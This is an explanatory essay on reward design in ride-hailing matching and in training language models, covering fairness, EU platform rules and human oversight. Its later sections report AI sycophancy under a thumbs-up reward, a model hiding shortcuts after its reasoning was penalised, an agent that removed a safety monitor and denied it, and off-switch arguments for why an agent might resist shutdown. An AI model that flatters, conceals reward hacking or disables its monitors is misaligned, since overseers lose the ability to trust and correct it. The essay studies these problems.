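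Azagirre and colleagues describe Lyft's matching system as the first documented one that learns in real time. Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a "Win-Win-Win"* (2023) more broadly calls it the first documented use of reinforcement learning by a ride-hailing company, but DiDi's work with reinforcement learning came earlier.

### Dollars as a stand-in for everyone's interests

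In Lyft's system, the reward is the driver's dollar earnings from a trip, or zero while the driver is idle. This is convenient because Lyft records earnings for every trip and doesn't have to ask anyone how satisfied they are. A driver normally earns a fare only if a rider wanted the trip and both completed it, and Lyft earns money from the same trip. Using dollars also avoids having to choose weights, much as market prices did for the mine owner.

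But market prices give more weight to people who spend more. A $45 trip to a restaurant counts three times as much as a $15 trip to a hospital. A rider's wait counts only if it leads to a cancellation or uses driver time that could have earned another fare. The reward also leaves out the driver's fuel costs, safety and any wish to finish the day near home. It doesn't depend on who receives the money, so an extra $10 counts the same whether the driver has earned $50 or $300 that day.

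Azagirre and colleagues describe the reward as the driver's earnings in one passage and as the trip fare in others. The difference matters if Lyft's share varies from trip to trip. Suppose one trip has a $20 fare and pays the driver $16, while another has a $22 fare and pays the driver $15. A reward based on earnings favours the first trip, while one based on fares favours the second. Uber's account gives the reward for a completed trip only as a symbol.

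### Switching the algorithm on and off

Companies usually test a change by giving it to a random half of their users. This doesn't work well for matching because both halves share the same drivers. If the new algorithm brings more drivers to the airport, riders matched by the old one will find it easier to get a ride there too, and the test will underestimate the benefit.

Lyft and Uber therefore ran switchback tests, in which the company alternates between the two algorithms by time period and everyone in a city gets the same one at any given time. In Lyft's simplified example, a random draw decides which algorithm runs from midnight to 1 a.m. on Monday, and the other runs for the next hour. Lyft reverses the order the following week, so each algorithm runs once in every hour of the week. Each region has its own random draws.

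In practice, Lyft had to plan for much longer periods, of more than four hours. The new algorithm can only move drivers by giving them trips, so most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. The team discarded data from around each switch. The tests ran for about a month in 2021 and covered all of Lyft's cities.

| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Lyft | Requests for which it found no driver | −13% |
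| Lyft | Cancellations by riders | −3% |
| Lyft | Share of rides with a five-star rating | +1% |
| Lyft | Revenue | More than $30 million extra a year |
| Uber | Driver earnings | +0.52% |
| Uber | Cancellations by riders | −2.2% |

The percentages for cancellations and unserved requests are relative. If Lyft had previously failed to find a driver for 10 of every 100 requests, it would now fail for 8.7. The revenue figure comes from Lyft's internal models, which extrapolate the test to a full year.

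This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison like the one behind Tennessee's crash figures, because both algorithms ran in the same cities with similar traffic. The tests were also very large, although neither company's account includes margins of error for these results.

Switching every few hours can't show how people respond over months. If driving becomes more profitable, more people may sign up to drive. The extra earnings would then be spread over more drivers, and each driver's hourly income could fall back towards its old level, while riders would still have shorter waits.

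### A dollar a day, on average

Azagirre and colleagues conclude that drivers, riders and the platform all benefited. Sébastien Martin, a co-author, told Kellogg Insight that "there is literally no downside". The averages for riders support this. There is less evidence that drivers benefited, because the algorithm was built to raise their earnings but Lyft's results table omits them. The paper mentions "higher earnings opportunities", and Kellogg Insight reports that drivers' earnings rose in line with revenue.

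Martin attributes the gain to better use of drivers' time. Less driving without a passenger should save fuel on each trip, but a busier driver covers more miles and has fewer breaks. Hourly income after expenses would be a better measure of whether drivers benefited.

Uber reports that drivers' earnings rose by 0.52% on average, or about $1.04 a day for a driver who earns $200. The average would be the same if half the drivers gained $8 a day and the other half lost $5.92, and the published result does not rule this out.

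The scoring formula may help some badly placed drivers. Suppose two drivers are equally far from a rider, one in an area worth $225 and the other in an area worth $190. The formula subtracts the value of the driver's location, so it gives the trip to the driver in the poorer area, who has less to lose by leaving. However, the formula relies on averages for each place and time. A driver who has to stop work in an hour gets no benefit from a trip that leads to good earnings two hours later.

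In *HCRide*, Jiang, Yang and Wang (2025) trained a matching system to consider drivers' preferences and fairness between passengers as well as efficiency. The system improved on earlier methods in all three, but the tests used trip records from Shenzhen and New York, so real drivers could not reject its matches.

Lyft and Uber probably already have the data to check how the gains are distributed. In a switchback test, most regular drivers work under both algorithms, so a company could compare earnings under each for new and experienced drivers, part-time and full-time drivers, and drivers who start in different neighbourhoods.

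### When completed trips rose and drivers' income fell

DiDi's tests in Brazil show more directly that riders' and drivers' interests can diverge. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) describes a learned system that decides whether to delay offering a trip to a particular driver in case a better match appears. *ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which now runs across DiDi's Brazilian market. Each team tested its full system and several versions with parts removed. The table compares EXHOLD with the rules it replaced, and ALIGN-HOLD with EXHOLD.

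| Version | Completed trips | Driver income |
|---|---|---|
| EXHOLD | +0.49% | +0.50% |
| EXHOLD without the reward term for waiting time | +0.07% | −0.29% |
| ALIGN-HOLD | +0.57% | +0.64% |
| ALIGN-HOLD without extra training on difficult cases | +0.10% | −0.26% |
| ALIGN-HOLD without the filter for ambiguous outcomes | +0.17% | −0.37% |

Three versions increased completed trips but reduced drivers' income, possibly because the additional trips were short or had low fares. A team that tracked only completed trips might have accepted any of these versions. The changes are small and DiDi reports no significance tests for these versions, so some of the changes could be due to chance. Still, they suggest that benefiting both sides depends on careful tuning and on measuring the outcomes for each.

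The tests of EXHOLD alternated every 30 minutes, much less than the two to three hours Lyft's measures took to settle, so any effect on where drivers ended up would have carried over into the next period. But EXHOLD delays an offer by at most 30 seconds and probably moves drivers around less than Lyft's algorithm does.

### What a completed trip reveals

EXHOLD's reward was a set of hand-picked numbers. In Liu and colleagues' example, a completed trip earns 1 point. A passenger's cancellation subtracts 0.6 points before a driver accepts and 1.2 after, and a driver's cancellation subtracts 0.8. The program then adjusts these values for waiting time and for how strongly it chose to delay the offer.

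They write that both kinds of passenger cancellation should be penalized more heavily than a driver's, though the 0.6 in their example doesn't fit this. They give the technical reason that problems on the passenger's side are harder to learn from DiDi's data. When they tested heavier penalties for driver cancellations, those cancellations fell slightly more, by 1.06% instead of 0.92%. But passenger cancellations after acceptance fell by only 1.20% instead of 1.99%, and driver income rose by less.

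ALIGN-HOLD replaced these numbers with a reward model, a neural network that learns from the behaviour of passengers and drivers. The team collected pairs of related matches, such as two attempts to find a driver for the same passenger, where only one led to a completed trip. It trained the network to give a higher score to the match that led to a completed trip, which the network did for 84.5% of new pairs.

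This removes the need to decide how bad each kind of cancellation is, but it assumes that people prefer whatever leads to a completed trip. Drivers sometimes complete trips they would rather have refused. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research across a dozen countries, in which drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because declining could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. If something similar happened in Brazil, ALIGN-HOLD would count such a trip as a good match. Researchers could test this assumption by asking a sample of drivers whether they would have declined a trip if doing so had no consequences.

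### Riders in quiet neighbourhoods

Uber says its method nudges matches towards high-value places and times and away from low-value ones. When drivers are scarce, a rider going to a low-value area may therefore wait longer, as Rider 2 did. People who live there could also wait longer when they want to leave, because fewer drivers will have just dropped someone off nearby.

A shortage of drivers can raise an area's value, because if many residents request rides, a driver who arrives there will quickly get another fare. Lyft's paper gives the example of an airport that is short of drivers, where it may help to match inbound riders as fast as possible. The method can therefore improve service in some neglected neighbourhoods. Areas with few requests or low fares are the most likely to lose.

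Poor service could also reduce the demand that the company records, because residents who have given up on getting a ride may stop opening the app. The area's value would then stay low even if many people there would use a better service.

Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2022) note in *Improving Zonal Fairness While Maintaining Efficiency in Rideshare Matching* that, in simulation, maximising the overall share of requests served can leave large gaps in that share between parts of a city.

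Lyft and Uber publish field results as averages over many cities, which are too coarse to show whether this has happened there. DiDi's results cover five cities separately, and all five improved on the main measures, but a city can improve while one of its districts gets worse. Liu and colleagues report that EXHOLD delays offers more often where demand is weak and requests are sparse, which they consider sensible because risky matches are more common there. The direct delay is small because it is capped at 30 seconds, but the paper doesn't report whether riders in those areas waited longer overall.

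A company could check by counting unserved requests and measuring average waits for each neighbourhood, both for trips that start there and for trips that end there. Including trips that end there is important because a rider's destination can affect their chance of getting a driver.

### The same values for driverless cars

Uber now also uses its value function to match driverless cars with riders and to move empty cars to places where it expects demand. The function learned which places are valuable from trips on Uber's platform, including those of human drivers. These drivers may now have to compete with driverless cars for trips.

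Suppose an area has ten requests an hour and five drivers, who each get two trips. If Uber sends three driverless cars there and the trips are shared equally, each driver gets 1.25 trips instead. Some drivers will probably move elsewhere, which would reduce the loss for those who stay but increase competition in other areas.

Driverless cars could also help human drivers and riders. They can wait in a quiet suburb without taking up a driver's time, so a company could use them to serve places that drivers avoid. Whether it does so depends on its objective. Uber's stated aims are a better experience for riders and a more productive fleet, and it reports no results for human drivers who work in the same areas as the driverless cars. The 0.52% rise in driver earnings that it reports comes from tests of the ordinary matching system, before it applied the values to driverless cars.

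### Who can overrule a match

Uber checks the network's accuracy by comparing its estimates with the average outcomes of real drivers' journeys. If the two diverge too far, the matching system automatically uses the estimates less often, so nobody has to intervene, which is useful for a system that runs in hundreds of cities. The rest of the matching software keeps working and serves as a fallback controller.

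This safeguard catches bad predictions but wouldn't detect unfair results. A model that correctly predicts low driver earnings in a neighbourhood passes the test, however long residents there wait. Uber could set similar thresholds for waiting times in each area and reduce the model's influence wherever waits increase too much.

DiDi limits unnecessary delays to 1% of the trips that would have gone ahead anyway. Its systems also monitor cancellations and other service measures, and can automatically revert to an earlier version.

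Lyft could switch its algorithm off, as it did repeatedly during the tests, but understanding it well enough to know when to intervene is harder. "You give away a lot of control," Martin told Kellogg Insight. For example, a team testing a new price needs everything else to stay constant, but the matching algorithm keeps adjusting to the market. An early version also made a significant number of poor matches because it ignored some details of how the marketplace works.

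Drivers can decline a trip, but declining doesn't change the scores that produced the offer, and the Human Rights Watch interviews suggest that many drivers don't feel free to decline. Companies have also penalised workers for being unavailable. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a 2020 ruling in which a Bologna court found that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced delivery riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike.

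### Europe's rules on automated management

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which became law in 2024, gives people who work through apps a right to information about the automated systems that manage them. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026), they can also contest decisions that affect their working conditions and have a human review the significant ones. The directive allows only a human to suspend or dismiss a worker.

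Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, but only four did so in time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries listed with a Hungarian report on the deadline (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only Italy, Estonia and Slovakia, and noted that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. A directive mainly binds governments, so drivers in the other 23 countries generally can't yet enforce the new rights against a private company.

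Older law already addresses some of the same issues. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without proper notice or adequate human review. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022 (Xinhua, 2026, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*). The fine was the second-largest ever under European privacy law (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*). Uber said it would appeal.

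That case concerned suspensions, which are few enough for a person to review one by one. The software makes thousands of matches every minute, too many to review that way, and a single match rarely affects a driver much. A driver who gets slightly worse trips all year could lose far more, but would need data on other drivers to notice. Human oversight of matching would be more useful if it examined patterns, such as earnings and waiting times by area and by group of drivers.

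The directive also requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. This is simple enough when engineers replace an algorithm or change its reward. But Lyft's method updates its estimates continuously and Uber's does so weekly, so a system can start treating drivers differently without anyone deciding to change it. National laws could address this by requiring consultation on the reward and on the limits within which the system may adjust itself.

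## What changes when the agent is a language model that can act on its own supervision

Lyft's matching program can change which driver gets a trip but not the software that monitors it, whereas an agent built on a language model can sometimes change its own monitoring software. A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, like the ones behind ChatGPT. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read files, run programs and send messages until it finishes a task. Companies train these agents with reinforcement learning, so their engineers also have to choose weights, set limits and decide who can switch the system off.

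### A thumbs-up in the reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. A model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape the finished model's behaviour, just as w decided between policies A and B for the lifts.

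On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

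OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| | Main signal | User ratings | Total with ratings weighted 0.3 | Total with ratings weighted 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 8 | 5 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 8.7 | 11.4 |

Suppose two changes each add 0.3 to the weight on users' approval. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one, but with both, the flattering answer scores higher. Engineers who tested the changes separately would approve both.

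OpenAI also tested the combined model, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users went well, but such trials rely on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will do well on a test that counts them. The evaluation of the speed-limit signs in Tennessee had a similar problem, because researchers checked the signs against the same radar that controlled them. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

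Ratings also come only from the person in the conversation. If someone asks for help with a furious letter to their sister, a thumbs-up records how the writer felt at that moment. The sister can't rate the letter, and the writer may regret it a week later.

The fallback worked well. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version had been in public use until a few days earlier, so it still worked well.

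OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. In effect, it added a limit on which models it can release, alongside the weights it gives different objectives in training.

### Harmlessness as a limit on helpfulness

Researchers had already started building limits into the training itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a chatbot, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. An answer that explains how to pick a lock may be both helpful and harmful. A person who can give only one verdict has to weigh those qualities privately, and the data doesn't record how they weighed them.

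Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people about helpfulness and harm separately. They trained one network to score helpfulness and another to score harm, with a harm score above zero meaning that the answer is harmful. They then trained the language model to

maximise average helpfulness, while keeping average harm at or below zero.

A Lagrange multiplier enforced the limit, as in the lift example. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to the paper's test questions fell from 53% to about 2.5%. The model was small and old by current standards, but later work still builds on this design.

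A limit on average harm lets safe answers offset harmful ones. If 90 answers have a harm score of −1 and ten have a score of +8, the average is −0.1, so the model meets a limit of zero while giving ten harmful answers. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method applies the limit to each prompt separately, so an overcautious answer to one question can't offset a dangerous answer to another.

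In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues account for uncertainty by training the model against a deliberately pessimistic version of the safety limit and then testing whether it meets the real limit with high confidence. BCOOLER, the chiller controller, used a safety margin for the same reason.

Limits can also stop a reward signal from dominating the others. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) combined several signals and found that, past a certain point for each, a higher score went with worse text. They used limits to keep the model from pushing any signal past that point. In the GPT-4o example, suppose user ratings above 7 no longer add to the total. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer now scores 6 + 0.6 × 7 = 10.2, and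 the candid one scores higher, at 11.0.

All these methods limit a network's estimate of harm, which can differ from the actual harm. The chiller plant had the same weakness, since its temperature limit applied to a thermometer reading. A model that maximises helpfulness within that limit will tend to find harmful answers that the network rates as harmless.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended.

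*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, the model used 61% fewer words associated with shortcuts, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start the figures would be as follows.

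| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, the number of hidden shortcuts quadrupled. The number the model admitted fell by only about 10%, so most of the 61% drop in wording probably came from the model discussing its shortcuts more briefly. Anyone who tracked only the wording would have thought the model was becoming more honest in its work.

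In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the penalised run was small and not part of any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards instead of designing it as an experiment. The effect in a large model could therefore be bigger or smaller.

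BCOOLER could exploit a badly calibrated thermometer but could not change the thermometer's readings. A language model's written reasoning is easier to distort because the model being trained produces it. Google therefore avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The drawback is that engineers may see misbehaviour in the reasoning and have to correct it indirectly, for example by improving the checks on the finished work.

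*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The Google run suggests that such results are most convincing when evaluators examine both what a model did and what it admitted.

### OpenAI's ranking of whose wishes count

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, settles many conflicts by ranking the people who give instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build products on the model direct it within those boundaries, and users direct it within the limits set by both.

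According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because neither users nor developers can override the hard safety rules. But it should generally mock a user who asks it to, because the request outranks a default rule against abuse.

The Model Spec ranks people's instructions in a strict order of priority, just as the lift controller ranked waiting above energy use. Users have far more influence under the Model Spec than energy use had over the lifts, because OpenAI keeps the hard rules few and most requests don't involve them.

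In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the five values frequently conflict and that the ranking of instructions is fundamentally unchanged. The values have no published weights, so when people want different things, the outcome still depends in large part on that ranking.

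Some stakeholders can't give the model instructions. If a landlord uses the model to answer tenants' questions, the landlord counts as the developer and the tenants as users, but a neighbour who suffers from a tenant's noise has neither role. The rules against harm protect the neighbour, and so does the value of care, which covers everyone a response affects.

A change in October may slightly weaken that protection. The rule that the model should control the side effects of its actions used to be a top-level rule, which nobody outside OpenAI can override. It is now a user-level rule, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but cites an assessment generated by Opus, one of Anthropic's AI models, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. The neighbour would still have been safer if the rule had stayed at the top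 level.

### Letting people vote on the objective

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) propose giving more people a formal say through social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They want developers to use it to decide whose feedback to collect, what to ask and how to combine the answers.

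Ordinary training from human feedback already uses a voting rule, though its designers may not have meant to choose one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when people disagree, fitting one reward model to their comparisons amounts to a Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often people prefer it to the others.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
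|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | C |
| 40 | B | C | A |

If every pair comes up equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons, A wins 60% and C wins 20%. Training therefore favours B, although 60 people out of 100 prefer A. That might be a good compromise, since B is nobody's last choice. But if the engineers never show people answer C, A wins, so the engineers can change the result, probably without realising it, by choosing which answers people compare.

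*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more basic fault in standard training, which for a simple class of reward models can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. The paper proposes voting rules that avoid this.

Another option is to help the group that the model serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this using a separate reward estimate for each group of raters with similar preferences. In the paper's tests, this improved results for minority groups without making the majority worse off. This approach is a stricter version of the generalised Gini measure.

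Voting also has drawbacks. Somebody must still decide who votes, which answers they compare and which rule combines the votes. GPT-4o's thumbs-up signal was a crude vote in which users judged only their own conversations, and it made the model worse. OpenAI's ranking is more predictable, and anyone can read it and see who has the final say. OpenAI says that its staff have changed the document in response to public feedback, but that they approve the final text.

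The approaches can be combined. For example, a representative group could vote on default behaviour, such as how bluntly a model should criticise someone's work, while fixed limits protect people whom the majority might be willing to harm.

### Learning from an interruption

People can use voting and ranking to help decide what a system should do, but they also need to be able to stop it. A learning program may treat being stopped as a loss and try to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, using the example of a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. Fetching is more valuable, but staff bring the robot back in when it rains.

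Suppose a robot earns 6 points for sorting indoors and 10 for fetching outdoors, but staff stop half of its outdoor trips, which then earn nothing. Sarsa, a learning method, estimates an action's value from what the robot actually does next, including what staff make it do. Its estimate for going outside is 5, the average of 10 and 0, so the robot learns to stay indoors. If the robot could lock the door behind it, it might instead learn to go out and do that.

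Q-learning, a closely related method, values an action by the best thing the robot could do next. It values going outside at 10, whether or not staff intervene, so the robot keeps going out and gains nothing from preventing interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run the program acts as if nobody will interrupt it again. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible after a small change.

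These proofs assume that the program keeps returning to the same limited set of situations and that interruptions still leave it enough chances to try every action. They describe what the program will have learned after unlimited practice, so they offer little reassurance about an agent doing an unfamiliar task once.

Developers often train language-model agents by scoring a whole attempt and making all of its steps more or less likely depending on the score. This method is closer to Sarsa, because an attempt that somebody stops halfway usually earns a low score. Developers could leave interrupted attempts out of the training data, which works in the robot example because the remaining outdoor trips all earn 10. But if staff stopped an agent because it was deleting the wrong files, the agent should learn from that attempt.

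### When a robot would let itself be switched off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) approaches the problem by modeling a robot that aims to do what is good for a person but is uncertain what the person wants, and therefore whether a given action would be good for them. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

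Suppose a good action is worth 1 and a bad one −1. The robot believes the action is good with probability p, and the person judges such actions correctly with probability q. The robot then expects these results.

- Acting immediately is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.
- Letting the person decide is worth pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − 1.

The robot does better by letting the person decide whenever the person's chance of being right is higher than the robot's confidence in its own action. If the robot is 60% sure and the person is right 80% of the time, deciding alone is worth 0.2 and asking is worth 0.4. If the robot is 90% sure and the person is still right 80% of the time, deciding alone is worth 0.8 and asking is worth 0.7, so the robot would bypass the off switch.

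The paper's best-known result is that when the person is always right, the robot never loses by asking and gains whenever it has any doubt. When the person makes mistakes, the incentive to ask depends on how the robot's uncertainty compares with the person's error rate. A more capable system may be less uncertain, perhaps with good reason, so the incentive could disappear as systems improve. An overconfident system would also lose it.

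Later papers test these assumptions. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a robot may ignore its off switch if its programmers make mistakes about what people might want. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) considers people who see only part of what the robot sees. Even if those people are perfectly rational, the robot sometimes does better by avoiding shutdown, because it knows something they don't.

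Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried adjusting a robot's goal so that a shutdown is worth exactly as much to the robot as carrying on. The robot then gains nothing by blocking the off switch, but it also gains nothing by keeping the switch working, so it might build a second program that ignores the switch.

### Twelve settings or a whole computer

BCOOLER needed none of this theory, because it looked only 15 minutes ahead and none of its twelve settings touched its switch.

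A language-model agent may work for hours on a computer where the monitoring program, its settings and the list of who may change them are stored as files. If the agent can edit files and permissions, it may be able to change its own supervision. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions OpenAI's October 2026 statement that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

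An agent can have an incentive to disable its monitor even if it has no desire to survive. Suppose it earns 1 point for finishing a job, and the monitor stops 20% of jobs. Leaving the monitor alone is worth 0.8 points on average, and disabling it is worth 1. If engineers detect half of all tampering, a penalty of more than 0.4 points removes the incentive. But disabling the monitor makes detection less likely. If engineers detect only 5% of cases, the penalty has to exceed 4 points.

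Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach is more reliable than adjusting that penalty. If the monitor runs on a separate computer and the agent has no permission to change it, the agent is in roughly the same position as BCOOLER. The distillation tower in Japan already had emergency systems outside its learned controller. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes similar layers of protection, including isolated environments for testing models, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring.

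These restrictions make agents less useful for some work. An agent that repairs a company's servers may need permission to change almost anything on them, including the parts its supervisors rely on. The company could require a person to approve any change to monitoring or permissions and let the agent handle the rest. This works only if such changes are rare enough for people to read them carefully.

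### Rules that exist only in words

Language models are also easier to supervise than a chiller controller in one respect, because they can apply a rule that nobody has written as a formula. The chiller plants needed 83 explicit limits, but a facility manager could tell a language-model agent to keep the clinic's air suitable for patients, and the agent might also consider stored medicines that the manager forgot to mention.

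OpenAI relies on this ability in its guidance on side effects, which asks the model to avoid irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the task and prevent unpleasant surprises, without giving a number for any of them. Its rules on supervision don't use numbers either. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new section under which models should stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that they should not evade restrictions by delegating the work, and should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test.

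An agent that can write can explain what it has found before it asks for a decision. In the off-switch game, a good explanation raises q, the chance that the person judges correctly, which gives the agent more reason to ask. It would also help with the problem Garber and colleagues identified, as long as the explanation is honest.

OpenAI tested how well its models follow such rules, using scenarios based on the Model Spec, and found that GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The tests predate the October revision and cover each rule with only a few examples, so the percentages don't show how often models break the rules in everyday use. The newer models did much better than GPT-4o, but they still failed too often for a company to rely on a written rule to protect an off switch.

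A model can understand a rule without following it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when the company was training GPT-4o with reward signals that encouraged flattery. So engineers who write rules in words still have to check which behavior the reward encourages.

Understanding people's wishes better does not settle disagreements between them. OpenAI writes about ethics and values, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." If the clinic wants drier air and the landlord wants a lower electricity bill, an agent could describe both positions accurately and suggest compromises, but the landlord, the clinic or a regulator would still have to decide how much the drier air is worth.
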